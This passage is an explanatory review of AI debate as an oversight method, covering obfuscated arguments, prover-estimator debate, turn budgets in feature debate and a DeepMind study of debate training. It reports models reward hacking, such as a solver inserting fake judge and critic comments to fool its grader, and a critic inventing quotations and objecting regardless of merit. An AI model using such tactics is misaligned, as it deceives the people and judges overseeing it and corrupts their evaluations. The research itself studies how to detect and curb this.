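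### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes described a harder version of this problem in 2020, after it appeared in physics debates between people. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a question into so many difficult parts that an honest opponent knows the argument must fail somewhere but can't find where.

Suppose A wants to defend a false claim *F*. A chooses some statement *P* that both debaters consider about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

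- *P* is true.
- If *P* is true, then *F* is true.

Since *F* is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the second if *P* is true and the first if *P* is false. B knows this but can't tell which one to attack. A can now defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which makes four claims. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After five rounds there are 32 claims, each with a 1 in 32 chance of being false.

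If B challenges one of the 32 claims at random and the judge checks it carefully, it will hold up 31 times out of 32. A claim from a sound argument of the same length would hold up every time, so the judge can rarely tell the two arguments apart with one check. To have a 90% chance of finding the false claim, the judge would have to check 29 of them, and the debate would no longer save much work. B can say that one of the claims must be wrong, but a dishonest B could say the same about a sound argument.

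A doesn't know which claim is false either, so this is not quite a strategic omission as defined earlier. But A does know, and doesn't disclose, that it chose the steps because they were hard to check. B may know this too, but often can't prove it to the judge. The physics experts had this difficulty. Sometimes their only reason for suspicion was a sense, built up over many problems, that this was a bad way to approach the question.

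In a transcript of a debate over an obfuscated argument, B would insist that the conclusion is wrong but keep changing which step it challenged, and every step the judge examined would seem sound. The transcript would look much the same if B were dishonestly attacking a long, correct argument. Developers therefore can't identify obfuscation from the text alone and need test questions with known answers.

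### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different set of rules that they first circulated in 2025. An earlier protocol had dealt with obfuscation by making debaters write out the entire argument, which is safe but gives up the main advantage of short debates. The new rules keep debates short and change who has to find the flaw. In outline:

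1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches something that a person can judge directly.
5. If Alice can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

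In earlier forms of recursive debate, Bob had to find the false step, but here he only needs to assign the steps probabilities that reflect reasonable uncertainty. If Alice has built an obfuscated argument, she doesn't know which step is false, so she can't show that any of Bob's probabilities is mistaken.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by expressing a little doubt about every step. Suppose all 32 of Alice's claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob gives each a probability of 31/32, or about 97%. If those probabilities were right, one claim would be false on average, and the argument might fail every time. To win, Alice must show that the probabilities should be 100% instead of 97%, and the judge may be unable to detect such a small difference.

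Now suppose that her conclusion needs only 20 of the 32 claims to be true. It fails only if at least 13 are false. If one is false on average, the chance of that is at most 1 in 13, so Bob's small doubts no longer matter much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not have a large effect on whether the main claim is true. In their example, a programmer supplies many tests, so the evidence as a whole is convincing even if a reviewer has doubts about each test. They prove that Alice can win against any dishonest Bob if she can find one stable way of breaking down a correct answer into claims she can resolve. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with roughly comparable computing effort, and this guarantee doesn't require stability. If every workable breakdown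 of a correct answer is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of caution and rejects the answer.

The proofs concern idealised debaters and assume that a person can answer the final small questions correctly. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which came from defining stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is, given others). The revised version of July 2026 instead uses the probability of each claim on its own.

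The protocol's guarantees don't cover whether Bob reveals a fact that Alice left out. Bob's only task is to give probabilities, so if he knows a damaging fact that she omitted, he can lower his estimate of the claim it affects and win without mentioning it. The judge then rejects a bad answer but doesn't learn what was wrong with it. The transcript would show only low probabilities that Alice failed to overturn, and it would look the same whether Bob was hiding a decisive fact, was honestly unsure, or faced a correct but unstable argument. A developer who needs the fact itself would have to require Bob to give reasons for his low estimates, which brings back the requirement that he be able to put those reasons into words in the space available.

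## Counting the turns needed to bring out a missing fact

A debater who knows a missing fact and wants to state it still needs a turn to do so. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out how many turns are enough in the feature debate model.

### The rules of feature debate

The world in this model is an endless list of facts, each a number between 0 and 1. (A yes/no fact is simply 0 or 1.) The question asks for some quantity *f* that depends on the facts and also lies between 0 and 1. The game runs as follows:

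1. Both debaters see every fact, and each answers the question with a number, *a*₁ or *a*₂.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first.
3. The debaters take turns, each time revealing one fact that has not yet come up, until each has had *N* turns.
4. The judge works out the expected value of *f* given the 2*N* revealed facts. Call this final belief *f̂*.
5. Debater 1 receives |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that. Whoever gave the answer closer to the judge's final belief wins.

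The judge can check one fact per debate, and the opponent would point the judge to any false one, so a debater never gains by lying. Kovařík and Carey therefore leave lies out. Their judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but does not consider why a debater chose to reveal that fact rather than another.

The error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of *f*. In this model, both debaters know everything and never lie, and the judge calculates correctly, so every error comes from what the debaters left unsaid. This makes the model a clean test of whether a turn budget is large enough.

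Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on at most *N* facts, *N* turns each are enough, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone, whatever the other does. The two debaters together could cover the same facts in half as many turns, but a debater can't count on help from an opponent who gains by leaving them out.

If the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, the debate is one turn short, so the guarantee no longer holds and the debate can be useless. The worst-case error can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

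### Four facts and three turns

Suppose a batch of medicine meets a safety standard only if it passes four tests, and the judge believes it has an independent 1/2 chance of passing each one. In fact, the batch passed all four. Alice argues that it meets the standard, and Bob argues that it doesn't.

Before anyone speaks, the judge gives the batch a 1/16 probability of meeting the standard. This rises to 1/8 when Alice reveals one pass, to 1/4 after a second, and to 1/2 after a third. Only a fourth pass would raise it to 1. Bob has no evidence against the batch and doesn't need any. The rules require him to reveal something on each turn, so he mentions the colour of the packaging and the weight of the boxes, which has the same effect as staying silent.

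With three turns each, the debate ends at 1/2. Both debaters can foresee this, so both answer 1/2, and the error is 1/2. Alice exposed three of the four facts Bob left out, but the judge still does no better than chance.

One turn before full disclosure, the judge's belief equals the prior probability of the last fact. If batches passed each test only 1% of the time, Alice's three revelations would bring the judge to 1%, and the error would be 0.99. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by using facts on a continuous scale. For example, a claim might be that four dials, each able to point anywhere between 0 and 1, all point exactly to 1. The judge gives this a probability of zero, even after seeing three of the dials, and becomes certain on seeing the fourth.

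Now suppose the batch had failed one test. Bob could reveal the failure in one turn, and the judge's belief would fall to 0 and stay there whatever Alice said. Showing that there is no failure takes as many turns as there are places where one could be, so the number of turns a debate needs depends on who is right. A developer whose debaters mostly hide single damaging facts needs far fewer turns than one whose debaters raise doubts by leaving out reassuring facts.

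The four-test question also causes little error on average. Of the 16 possible combinations of results, only the one with four passes produces any error, so the average error with three turns each is 1/32. Kovařík and Carey get an average error of 1/2 by asking whether the number of true facts is odd. If four coins lie under a cloth and someone uncovers three, the fourth still decides whether the number of heads is odd, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2. Either debater can keep it there by never uncovering the last coin.

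### Stalling

Bob can use up Alice's turns as well as wait for them to run out. Kovařík and Carey model this by adding to the question an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix that cancels it. Until one of them is revealed, the judge's belief is the same as if neither existed. Once Bob reveals the problem, the belief drops to 0 until Alice reveals the fix.

In the medicine case, Bob might truthfully say that the batch spent a night above the permitted temperature, but leave out that a laboratory retested it afterwards. This is a palter, and Alice needs a turn to expose the omission. She needs more turns if the correction has several parts. For example, the judge may want to know whether the laboratory retested the right boxes, held a licence and repeated all four tests. In general, Alice may need *k* replies to answer one of Bob's arguments.

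If the batch has two such problems, each with a three-part fix, Alice needs 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 turns to mention every test and every part of both fixes, while Bob needs two to raise the problems. She can't safely save turns by waiting to see which problems he raises, because he may raise one after her last turn.

Bob can stall without penalty in feature debate because the judge doesn't mind half-truths. A 2018 suggestion was that judges should punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it. Under that rule, Alice could win by completely exposing just one of Bob's half-truths, which would take three turns in this example instead of ten. The rule would also give Bob a reason not to stall, provided the judge applies it.

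### Evidence that adds up

Real questions usually have considerations on both sides, none of them decisive. Kovařík and Carey treat this as a debate with independent evidence, in which each fact shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount whatever else the judge has heard. The log-odds of a belief *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 0 means 50%, positive numbers mean more than 50% and negative numbers less. The final log-odds are the starting value plus the shifts from all the facts revealed. A debater plays well by revealing the strongest remaining facts on their own side, then turning to irrelevant ones.

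Suppose the judge starts at 50%. Ten facts worth 0.5 each support the truth, and three facts worth 1.0 each count against it. A judge who heard everything would end at log-odds of 10 × 0.5 − 3 × 1.0 = 2.0, which is a belief of 88%. Alice argues for the truth and Bob argues against it.

| Turns each | Alice's facts | Bob's facts | Final log-odds | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
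| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

When each debater has three turns, the judge thinks the true claim is probably false, even though Alice knows all ten facts that support it and would gain by stating any of them. She leaves out seven only because she runs out of turns. She would need six turns for the judge to think the claim is as likely to be true as false.

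The table also shows that extra turns can make the result worse before they improve it. The judge is at 38% after one turn each and 18% after three, because Bob's case is short and strong while Alice's is long and made of small pieces. A developer who compared one turn with three might conclude that longer debates hurt and stop there, even though the judge would start to favor the truth four turns later.

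If debaters reveal their strongest facts first, no later fact on a debater's side can be stronger than the last one that debater revealed, so the judge can estimate how much the unsaid facts might matter. After three turns each, seven of the 13 facts remain. Alice's last fact was worth 0.5, so if all seven favour her they could add at most 3.5, which would take the log-odds from −1.5 to 2.0. If all seven favour Bob, they could subtract as much as 7.0. A judge who knew that 13 facts existed would therefore know that the debate had not settled the question. Judges rarely know how many facts there are, but if a side's last argument was about as strong as its first, they can infer that the side may have had plenty more to say.

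Short debates do much better when a few facts matter most. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each argument reveals just one binary digit of one fact, and in which the first fact can change the answer by at most *L*/2, the next by at most *L*/4, and so on. The error after *N* turns each is then at most

*L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋,

where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With *L* = 1, nine turns each bring the error to at most 1/8, and 25 turns bring it to at most 1/32, even though the answer may depend on infinitely many facts. The contrast with Alice's ten equal facts suggests what to ask about a proposed turn budget. The total number of relevant facts matters less than how much weight lies in the ones that a debater would have to leave out.

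### The 2018 digit experiment

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits is a feature debate with an imperfect judge. The honest debater and the liar took turns revealing single pixels of a white-on-black image to the judge, four or six in total. The judge was a classifier that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

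| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar's digit not fixed | Debate, both digits fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the share of images that the judge classified correctly. The judge did better with debate than with random pixels in every version, so the honest debater's choices helped the judge more than the liar's hurt.

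Fixing the liar's digit in advance made a bigger difference than two extra pixels. Four pixels with fixed digits gave 85.2%, and six pixels without gave 74.4%. Without a fixed digit, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could steer towards whichever one fit the pixels revealed so far. A liar that had committed to 8 had to keep arguing for 8. Irving and colleagues see this as a small-scale example of why short debates can succeed, since a claim made in advance reduces the number of arguments the honest side has to answer.

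Part of the improvement arose because the judge chose between only two candidates with fixed digits, but among ten with random pixels. The version without fixed digits is a fairer comparison with random pixels, and its gains were 11.5 points for four pixels and 15 points for six. However, the fixed-digit rules favored the liar in one way, because the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

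These debaters were also much better than trained ones are likely to be. Before each move, they used a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations and could run the judge itself to see how each would end. The results therefore describe how the game and its judge perform when debaters rarely miss a good move.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but in debates with fixed digits the liar succeeded mostly with false 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, those with some ink.

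An 8 looks roughly like a 5 with extra strokes that close its loops. Almost any inked pixel of a 5 could also belong to an 8, so a debater who falsely claims that a 5 is an 8 can support the claim with real pixels. The evidence against the 8 is the missing ink. The honest debater could have shown this by revealing a black background pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it.

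The honest debater knew the decisive fact, would have gained by revealing it and had turns left, but the rules allowed no move that expressed it. Feature debate avoids this problem by assuming that debaters can reveal any fact. The same problem can arise in a debate about a document if debaters may only quote from it, because no quotation directly shows, for example, that a contract has no cancellation clause.

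### Why short debates can still work

The counts so far suggest that debate takes many turns, but they come from a model in which each statement can cover only one fact. Kovařík and Carey consider this a serious limitation. They expect high-level claims, which commit a debater to many facts at once, to save time and to be critical for the success of debate.

In the medicine case, suppose Alice can say "the batch passed all four tests". If that is false, Bob can win by naming a test it failed. If it is true, he has no failure to name, and a judge who knows he would have named one can believe Alice after one turn. One claim and one chance to challenge it therefore replace the four turns.

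Irving and colleagues built a website to try this with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge didn't. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles to point to parts of the image, but each could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. One pixel is almost no evidence, yet Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play. They did not run a formal study. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green because it is part of the cat's eye, Bob can reveal that pixel to show that it isn't green. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right.

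The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,497 prime numbers below a million, one fewer than the true count. Bob can expose the missing prime without listing them all. He asks her for the count in each half of the range and points to the half where her number is wrong. She splits that half in two, he points again, and after about 20 splits they reach a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues argue that most long arguments are long because they have many branches, and a debate only has to follow the branch in dispute, since one decisive flaw is enough to defeat the argument.

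Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge must read in an idealised debate. Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, its two inputs and its output. For a computation with *s* steps, this is at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. They also show that no debate can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input.

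This result limits how much the judge has to read but not the length of the debate, since Alice still has to write down a million results. It also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and will find the bad step. If he can't find it, the debate runs into obfuscated arguments, as the physics debates did.

It is less obvious how to apply the method when the evidence is cumulative. None of Alice's ten facts is decisive, and Bob's three facts are all true, so neither side has a flaw to point to. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Alice could say that ten facts worth 0.5 each support her, that three worth 1.0 each count against her, and that the total is 2.0. Bob would then have to show that an entry is wrong or that she left something out. Alice then needs one turn instead of ten. Irving and colleagues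 expect this to work well when considerations combine by simple addition, as log-odds do here, but don't know whether it works in general. The approach also requires the debaters and the judge to agree on what each fact is worth.

Some experiments with language models support short debates. On programming and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, and that a single independent critique kept most of the benefit of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that adding a rebuttal when training debaters on mathematics helped with a deliberately weakened judge but not with their standard judge. In all of these tasks, an answer is either right or wrong and one real error can settle the matter, which is where a short debate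 should do best. The results therefore provide little evidence about questions like the one with ten small facts.

### The advantage of speaking last

If the turn budget is too small, the result may depend on who speaks last. The last speaker has seen everything the opponent will say and can choose a final fact that nobody will answer. Kovařík and Carey prove that speaking last is never a disadvantage in feature debate, and in an extreme example it is a large advantage.

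A lamp is on when an odd number of its eight switches are up. The judge believes that each switch has only a 1% chance of being up. In fact all eight are up, so the lamp is off. Each debater has three turns, and they reveal the switches one at a time:

| Switches revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the lamp is on | 7% | 93% | 6% | 95% | 4% | 97% | 2% |

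After each statement, the judge assumes that the switches not yet revealed are down and becomes very sure of the answer, then reverses it when another switch is revealed. If the last speaker wants the judge to believe that the lamp is on, they can always leave the judge's probability for "on" above 90% by revealing another switch if the judge currently believes it is off, and talking about something irrelevant otherwise. A last speaker who wants the judge to believe it is off can leave that probability below 10% in the same way.

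Kovařík and Carey show that when the order of speaking is random, any answer between the two possible final beliefs is equally good for a debater. If those beliefs differ by *δ*, at least one such answer must be *δ*/2 or more away from the truth. For the lamp, *δ* is above 0.8, so good play can produce an error of at least 0.4. A simple check is therefore to run the debate a second time with the order reversed, and to distrust the outcome if it changes substantially.

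The digit experiment shows this effect. With four pixels and no fixed digits, the honest debater won 68.4% of debates when it spoke last and 51.0% when it spoke first. With both digits fixed in advance, it won 86.7% and 83.8%, respectively. With six pixels, fixing the digits reduced the gap between speaking last and speaking first from about 14 points to 3. When both digits were fixed, the judge was right most often and speaking order mattered least, as the check would lead one to expect.

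Although a change of outcome shows that something is wrong, a stable outcome rules out only one kind of failure, so a debate can pass the check and still be wrong. In the medicine case with three turns each, the judge ends at 1/2 whoever speaks first. In the case with ten facts against three, the judge ends at 18% in both orders. Kovařík and Carey prove that order never matters when the evidence is independent, because each debater's best facts are the same whatever the other says.

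Irving and colleagues propose another check: asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still changing a lot at the end, the debate was too short. This catches the case with ten facts against three. If Alice speaks first, the judge's belief in the truth goes from 50% to 62%, 38%, 50%, 27%, 38% and finally 18%, so the last statement moves it by 20 points. The check also catches the medicine case, where Alice's last revelation doubles the judge's belief. But neither check catches the case with four dials, where the judge believes the wrong answer with complete confidence from the first turn to the last, in both orders.

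Developers can also try to remove the advantage of speaking last. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, having the judge compare two debates with opposite speaking orders, or giving one side a head start, as Go does for the player who moves second. These measures make the contest fairer to the debaters, but they don't bring out a fact that no debater had a turn to raise.

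### Choosing rules when the judge can hear only a few arguments

The judge in feature debate takes every fact at face value. A judge who can't hear more arguments might still learn more from the ones they hear by deciding in advance what each will count for. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study this in a small model that they solve completely.

Two debaters argue over a question with five independent, equally weighted aspects, each of which supports one side or the other. A listener wants to side with the debater who has at least three aspects in their favour, but can hear only two arguments. Both debaters know all five aspects, can't lie, and can raise only aspects that favour them. The aspects can fall in 32 ways, and a good set of rules leads to the wrong decision in as few of them as possible.

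The obvious rule is to let one debater speak and side with them if they can show any two favourable aspects. This gives the wrong result in ten of the 32 cases. Requiring both aspects to come from the first three, or both from the last two, reduces the errors to four. Anyone with three favourable aspects must have two in the same group, so a speaker who deserves to win always can. The four remaining errors occur when the speaker has only two favourable aspects and both are in the same group.

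Letting both debaters present one argument at the same time does worse, with at least five mistakes. The best arrangement is for one debater to raise an aspect and the other to answer it, which brings the number down to three. In one set of rules that achieves this, the permitted answers depend on the opening argument:

| The first debater raises aspect | The second debater wins only by answering with aspect |
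|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first debater raises aspect 1 and the second answers with aspect 4, the second loses, even though aspect 4 is just as good evidence as aspect 2. The listener has asked for aspect 2 and treats any other reply as an admission that aspect 2 favours the first debater. The rules therefore let the listener learn about aspects that nobody mentions.

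People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students had to pick the best reply from four cities where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Someone who answers Bangkok with Cairo appears to be avoiding Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 students chose Brussels.

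A debate designer could apply the same principle by telling debaters in advance which neighbouring subject a reply must address. If Alice cites a drug's results in adults, Bob must answer with its results in children or concede that point. But the listener in this model knows what the five aspects are and lacks only their values, whereas an omission is most dangerous when the judge doesn't know that the subject exists. Good rules may also be hard to put into words. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules that distinguish Far Eastern cities from others, the best two-sided debate led to seven mistakes, compared with four for a single speaker under an equally simple rule.

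They also point out that all the mistakes disappear if debaters can do more than raise single arguments. Under one set of rules, one debater lists three aspects and the other wins by showing that one of them is false. Only one argument then needs proof, as with the high-level claim in the medicine case. More complicated rules that also let a debater concede an aspect to the other side avoid every mistake too.

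*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to larger numbers. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity, and asks an economist on each side for four historical examples. One side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. Both can easily produce four good examples, so these don't seem to help the politician decide.

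To find out which side is better supported, the politician can put every possible set of four examples from each side into a random order before the debate and announce that the highest-ranked set wins. The side with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets, and the side with 8 can form only 70, so the better-supported side loses with probability 70 / 36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist also knows which examples the other has, a more elaborate rule picks the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

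The method depends on the examples carrying equal weight. With ten facts on one side, three on the other and three turns each, Alice could form 120 sets and Bob only one, so she would nearly always win. That is the right result if her facts are worth 0.5 each, but she would win just as often if they were worth 0.1 each and Bob had a much better case. The full table of outcomes for the politician's example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns, so Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such rules compactly. The politician learns which economist has more examples but doesn't hear 28 of the 32 on the better-supported side, any of which could be decisive for some other purpose.

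## What word limits do to a trained critic

When we count turns, we assume that each statement is long enough to explain its fact. A real debater must do so within a word limit, to a judge who may not follow. In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked for short statements mainly to make the debate easier for a human to judge. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters at Google DeepMind in 2026, needed a word limit because the critic won almost every debate without one.

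### How DeepMind trained a solver and a critic

The study concerns reward hacking, which means raising the score a judge gives without doing the task better. Developers often have one AI model grade another's work during training, and the model in training can learn what fools the grader. Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent makes this harder. Each debate ran as follows:

1. Alice, the solver, received a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. She reasoned in private, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
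2. Bob, the critic, read the problem and the solution, reasoned in private, and wrote a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the solution and the critique and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

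Alice's solution had no word limit. Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he ran over his.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has an answer key.

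The study compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the same judge graded her solutions without hearing from a critic. In the other, a program checked her final answers against the key, which gives a rough ceiling on what the judge-based methods could achieve.

| How Alice earned her reward | Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
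| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while her reward kept rising. A developer who has no answer key can't see the peak and stop there, so the two-point gain understates the value of a method whose accuracy doesn't decline afterwards.

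### Measuring the judge

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

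Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If Alice learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 69 correct answers but rejects only 5 wrong ones, its MCC drops to 0.29, while its accuracy drops only from 85% to 74%. The MCC would also fall if Bob talked the judge into rejecting correct answers, so it detects hacking by either debater.

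Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions has a gap that a critic could have pointed out in one sentence. A boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 was finished before lunch. Alice answered 128, assuming that the secretary types letter 9 first after lunch. However, the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and including those cases gives the correct total of 704. Alice also wrote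 that Bob could find no flaw and that this was an easy win, although this version had no Bob. The judge accepted the answer.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice didn't develop the same tricks, but still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

### Why the critic needed a limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won on almost all problems, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues blame the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer arguments whatever their content. In their blog post on the study, they add that Bob also benefits from moving second, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution.

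A critic that nearly always wins can stop the solver from learning. Alice, the solver, improves because correct answers earn more than wrong ones. If correct answers earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones earn 0.30, she can easily learn from the difference. If essays by Bob, the critic, push both averages down to about 0.02, most debates end eight votes to none against Alice, whether she was right or not.

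Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues found similar accuracy in the runs at 50, 100 and 150 words and in a run with a different prompt, so they combined all four in their main results. The results therefore don't identify a best limit, and no critic was trained with a limit between 150 words and none. At 150 words Bob already wrote more aggressively, with bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy didn't fall.

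The word limit restricts what Bob can explain but not what he can discover, because it doesn't apply to his private reasoning. How much this matters depends on the flaw. "The sign in line 3 should be negative" takes eight words. But if Bob objects that a theorem doesn't apply and the judge doesn't know the theorem, he has to state its conditions, identify the one that fails and explain why the answer changes as a result. Kenton and colleagues say that the limit keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth and that the judge may miss some of them as a result, but they don't estimate how many. They expect debate training to result in hacking by default unless developers restrict the players, and they would like to find restrictions with smaller drawbacks.

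### Real gaps and invented ones

Bob developed two main kinds of critique. One pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, and the judge found these convincing. The other questioned the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This rarely won a majority, but it sometimes won a vote or two. Each of the eight votes is worth 0.125, so the averaging that smooths Alice's training also rewards Bob for objections that usually fail.

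The first kind worked in a debate from a run with a 100-word limit. Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression. She reduced the problem to a single quantity *E*, worked out that *E* must be at least about 3.62, and calculated her answer at that value. She never checked that *E* could be 3.62. Bob said it couldn't, because a certain equation needed three positive solutions but would have only one real solution at that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and ruled against Alice. Her answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is about 15.97.

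Bob fitted this into 100 words because he only had to say where the gap was. He left the proof to the judge, whose response was many times longer.

In another debate, Alice correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms. Bob claimed that her answer "fails to prove" that there were no others. Her answer did prove this, because she had reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which can have at most two solutions. The judge again redid the algebra, and this time rejected the critique.

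The two critiques read much alike. Each contains the phrase "single, outcome-changing error", which comes from Bob's instructions, and an accusation that Alice left something unproved. The true accusation is more specific because it gives a value of *E* to test, but a judge who couldn't do the algebra would have little else to tell the two apart.

The scoring rule also weakens the link between finding a gap and winning. The judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. If Alice skips a necessary step and still reaches the right number, Bob should lose even if he accurately exposes the gap. Kenton and colleagues point out that this makes judging harder. Once Alice's reasoning is shown to be flawed, the judge can't rely on her answer and has to derive it independently.

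Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler way to prevent gaps, asking Alice for short, numbered steps without using a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version without a critic and then fell faster. They suspect that formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

### What the critic's instructions achieved

Bob's default instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that matter. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A second set of instructions, to give the strongest evidence against Alice and never suggest that she was right, led to the same behaviour. This happened because every vote for Alice lowered his reward, so he gained nothing by confirming a correct answer.

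In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob, the critic, may lie as long as his pressure makes Alice more accurate, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, though they admit that demanding a verdict in capital letters falls short of that ideal. Their reasoning suits a developer who wants a better solver, but not one who plans to show Bob's objections to users or auditors, because Bob learned to object whether or not anything was missing.

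### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge. It couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Against this judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the full solution and could have checked the quotations. Nearly all of Bob's valid critiques caught copying mistakes.

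A third turn, in which Alice answered the critique, helped the weakened judge but not the standard one. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues tried the extra turn with the standard judge only in preliminary runs, and they say it didn't help because that judge's performance was already stable.

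The kind of bluff Bob uses may explain the difference. When he invents a quotation, Alice can answer in one sentence that she never wrote it. A judge that can't check her solution line by line may depend on that denial, which is unnecessary for a judge that does.

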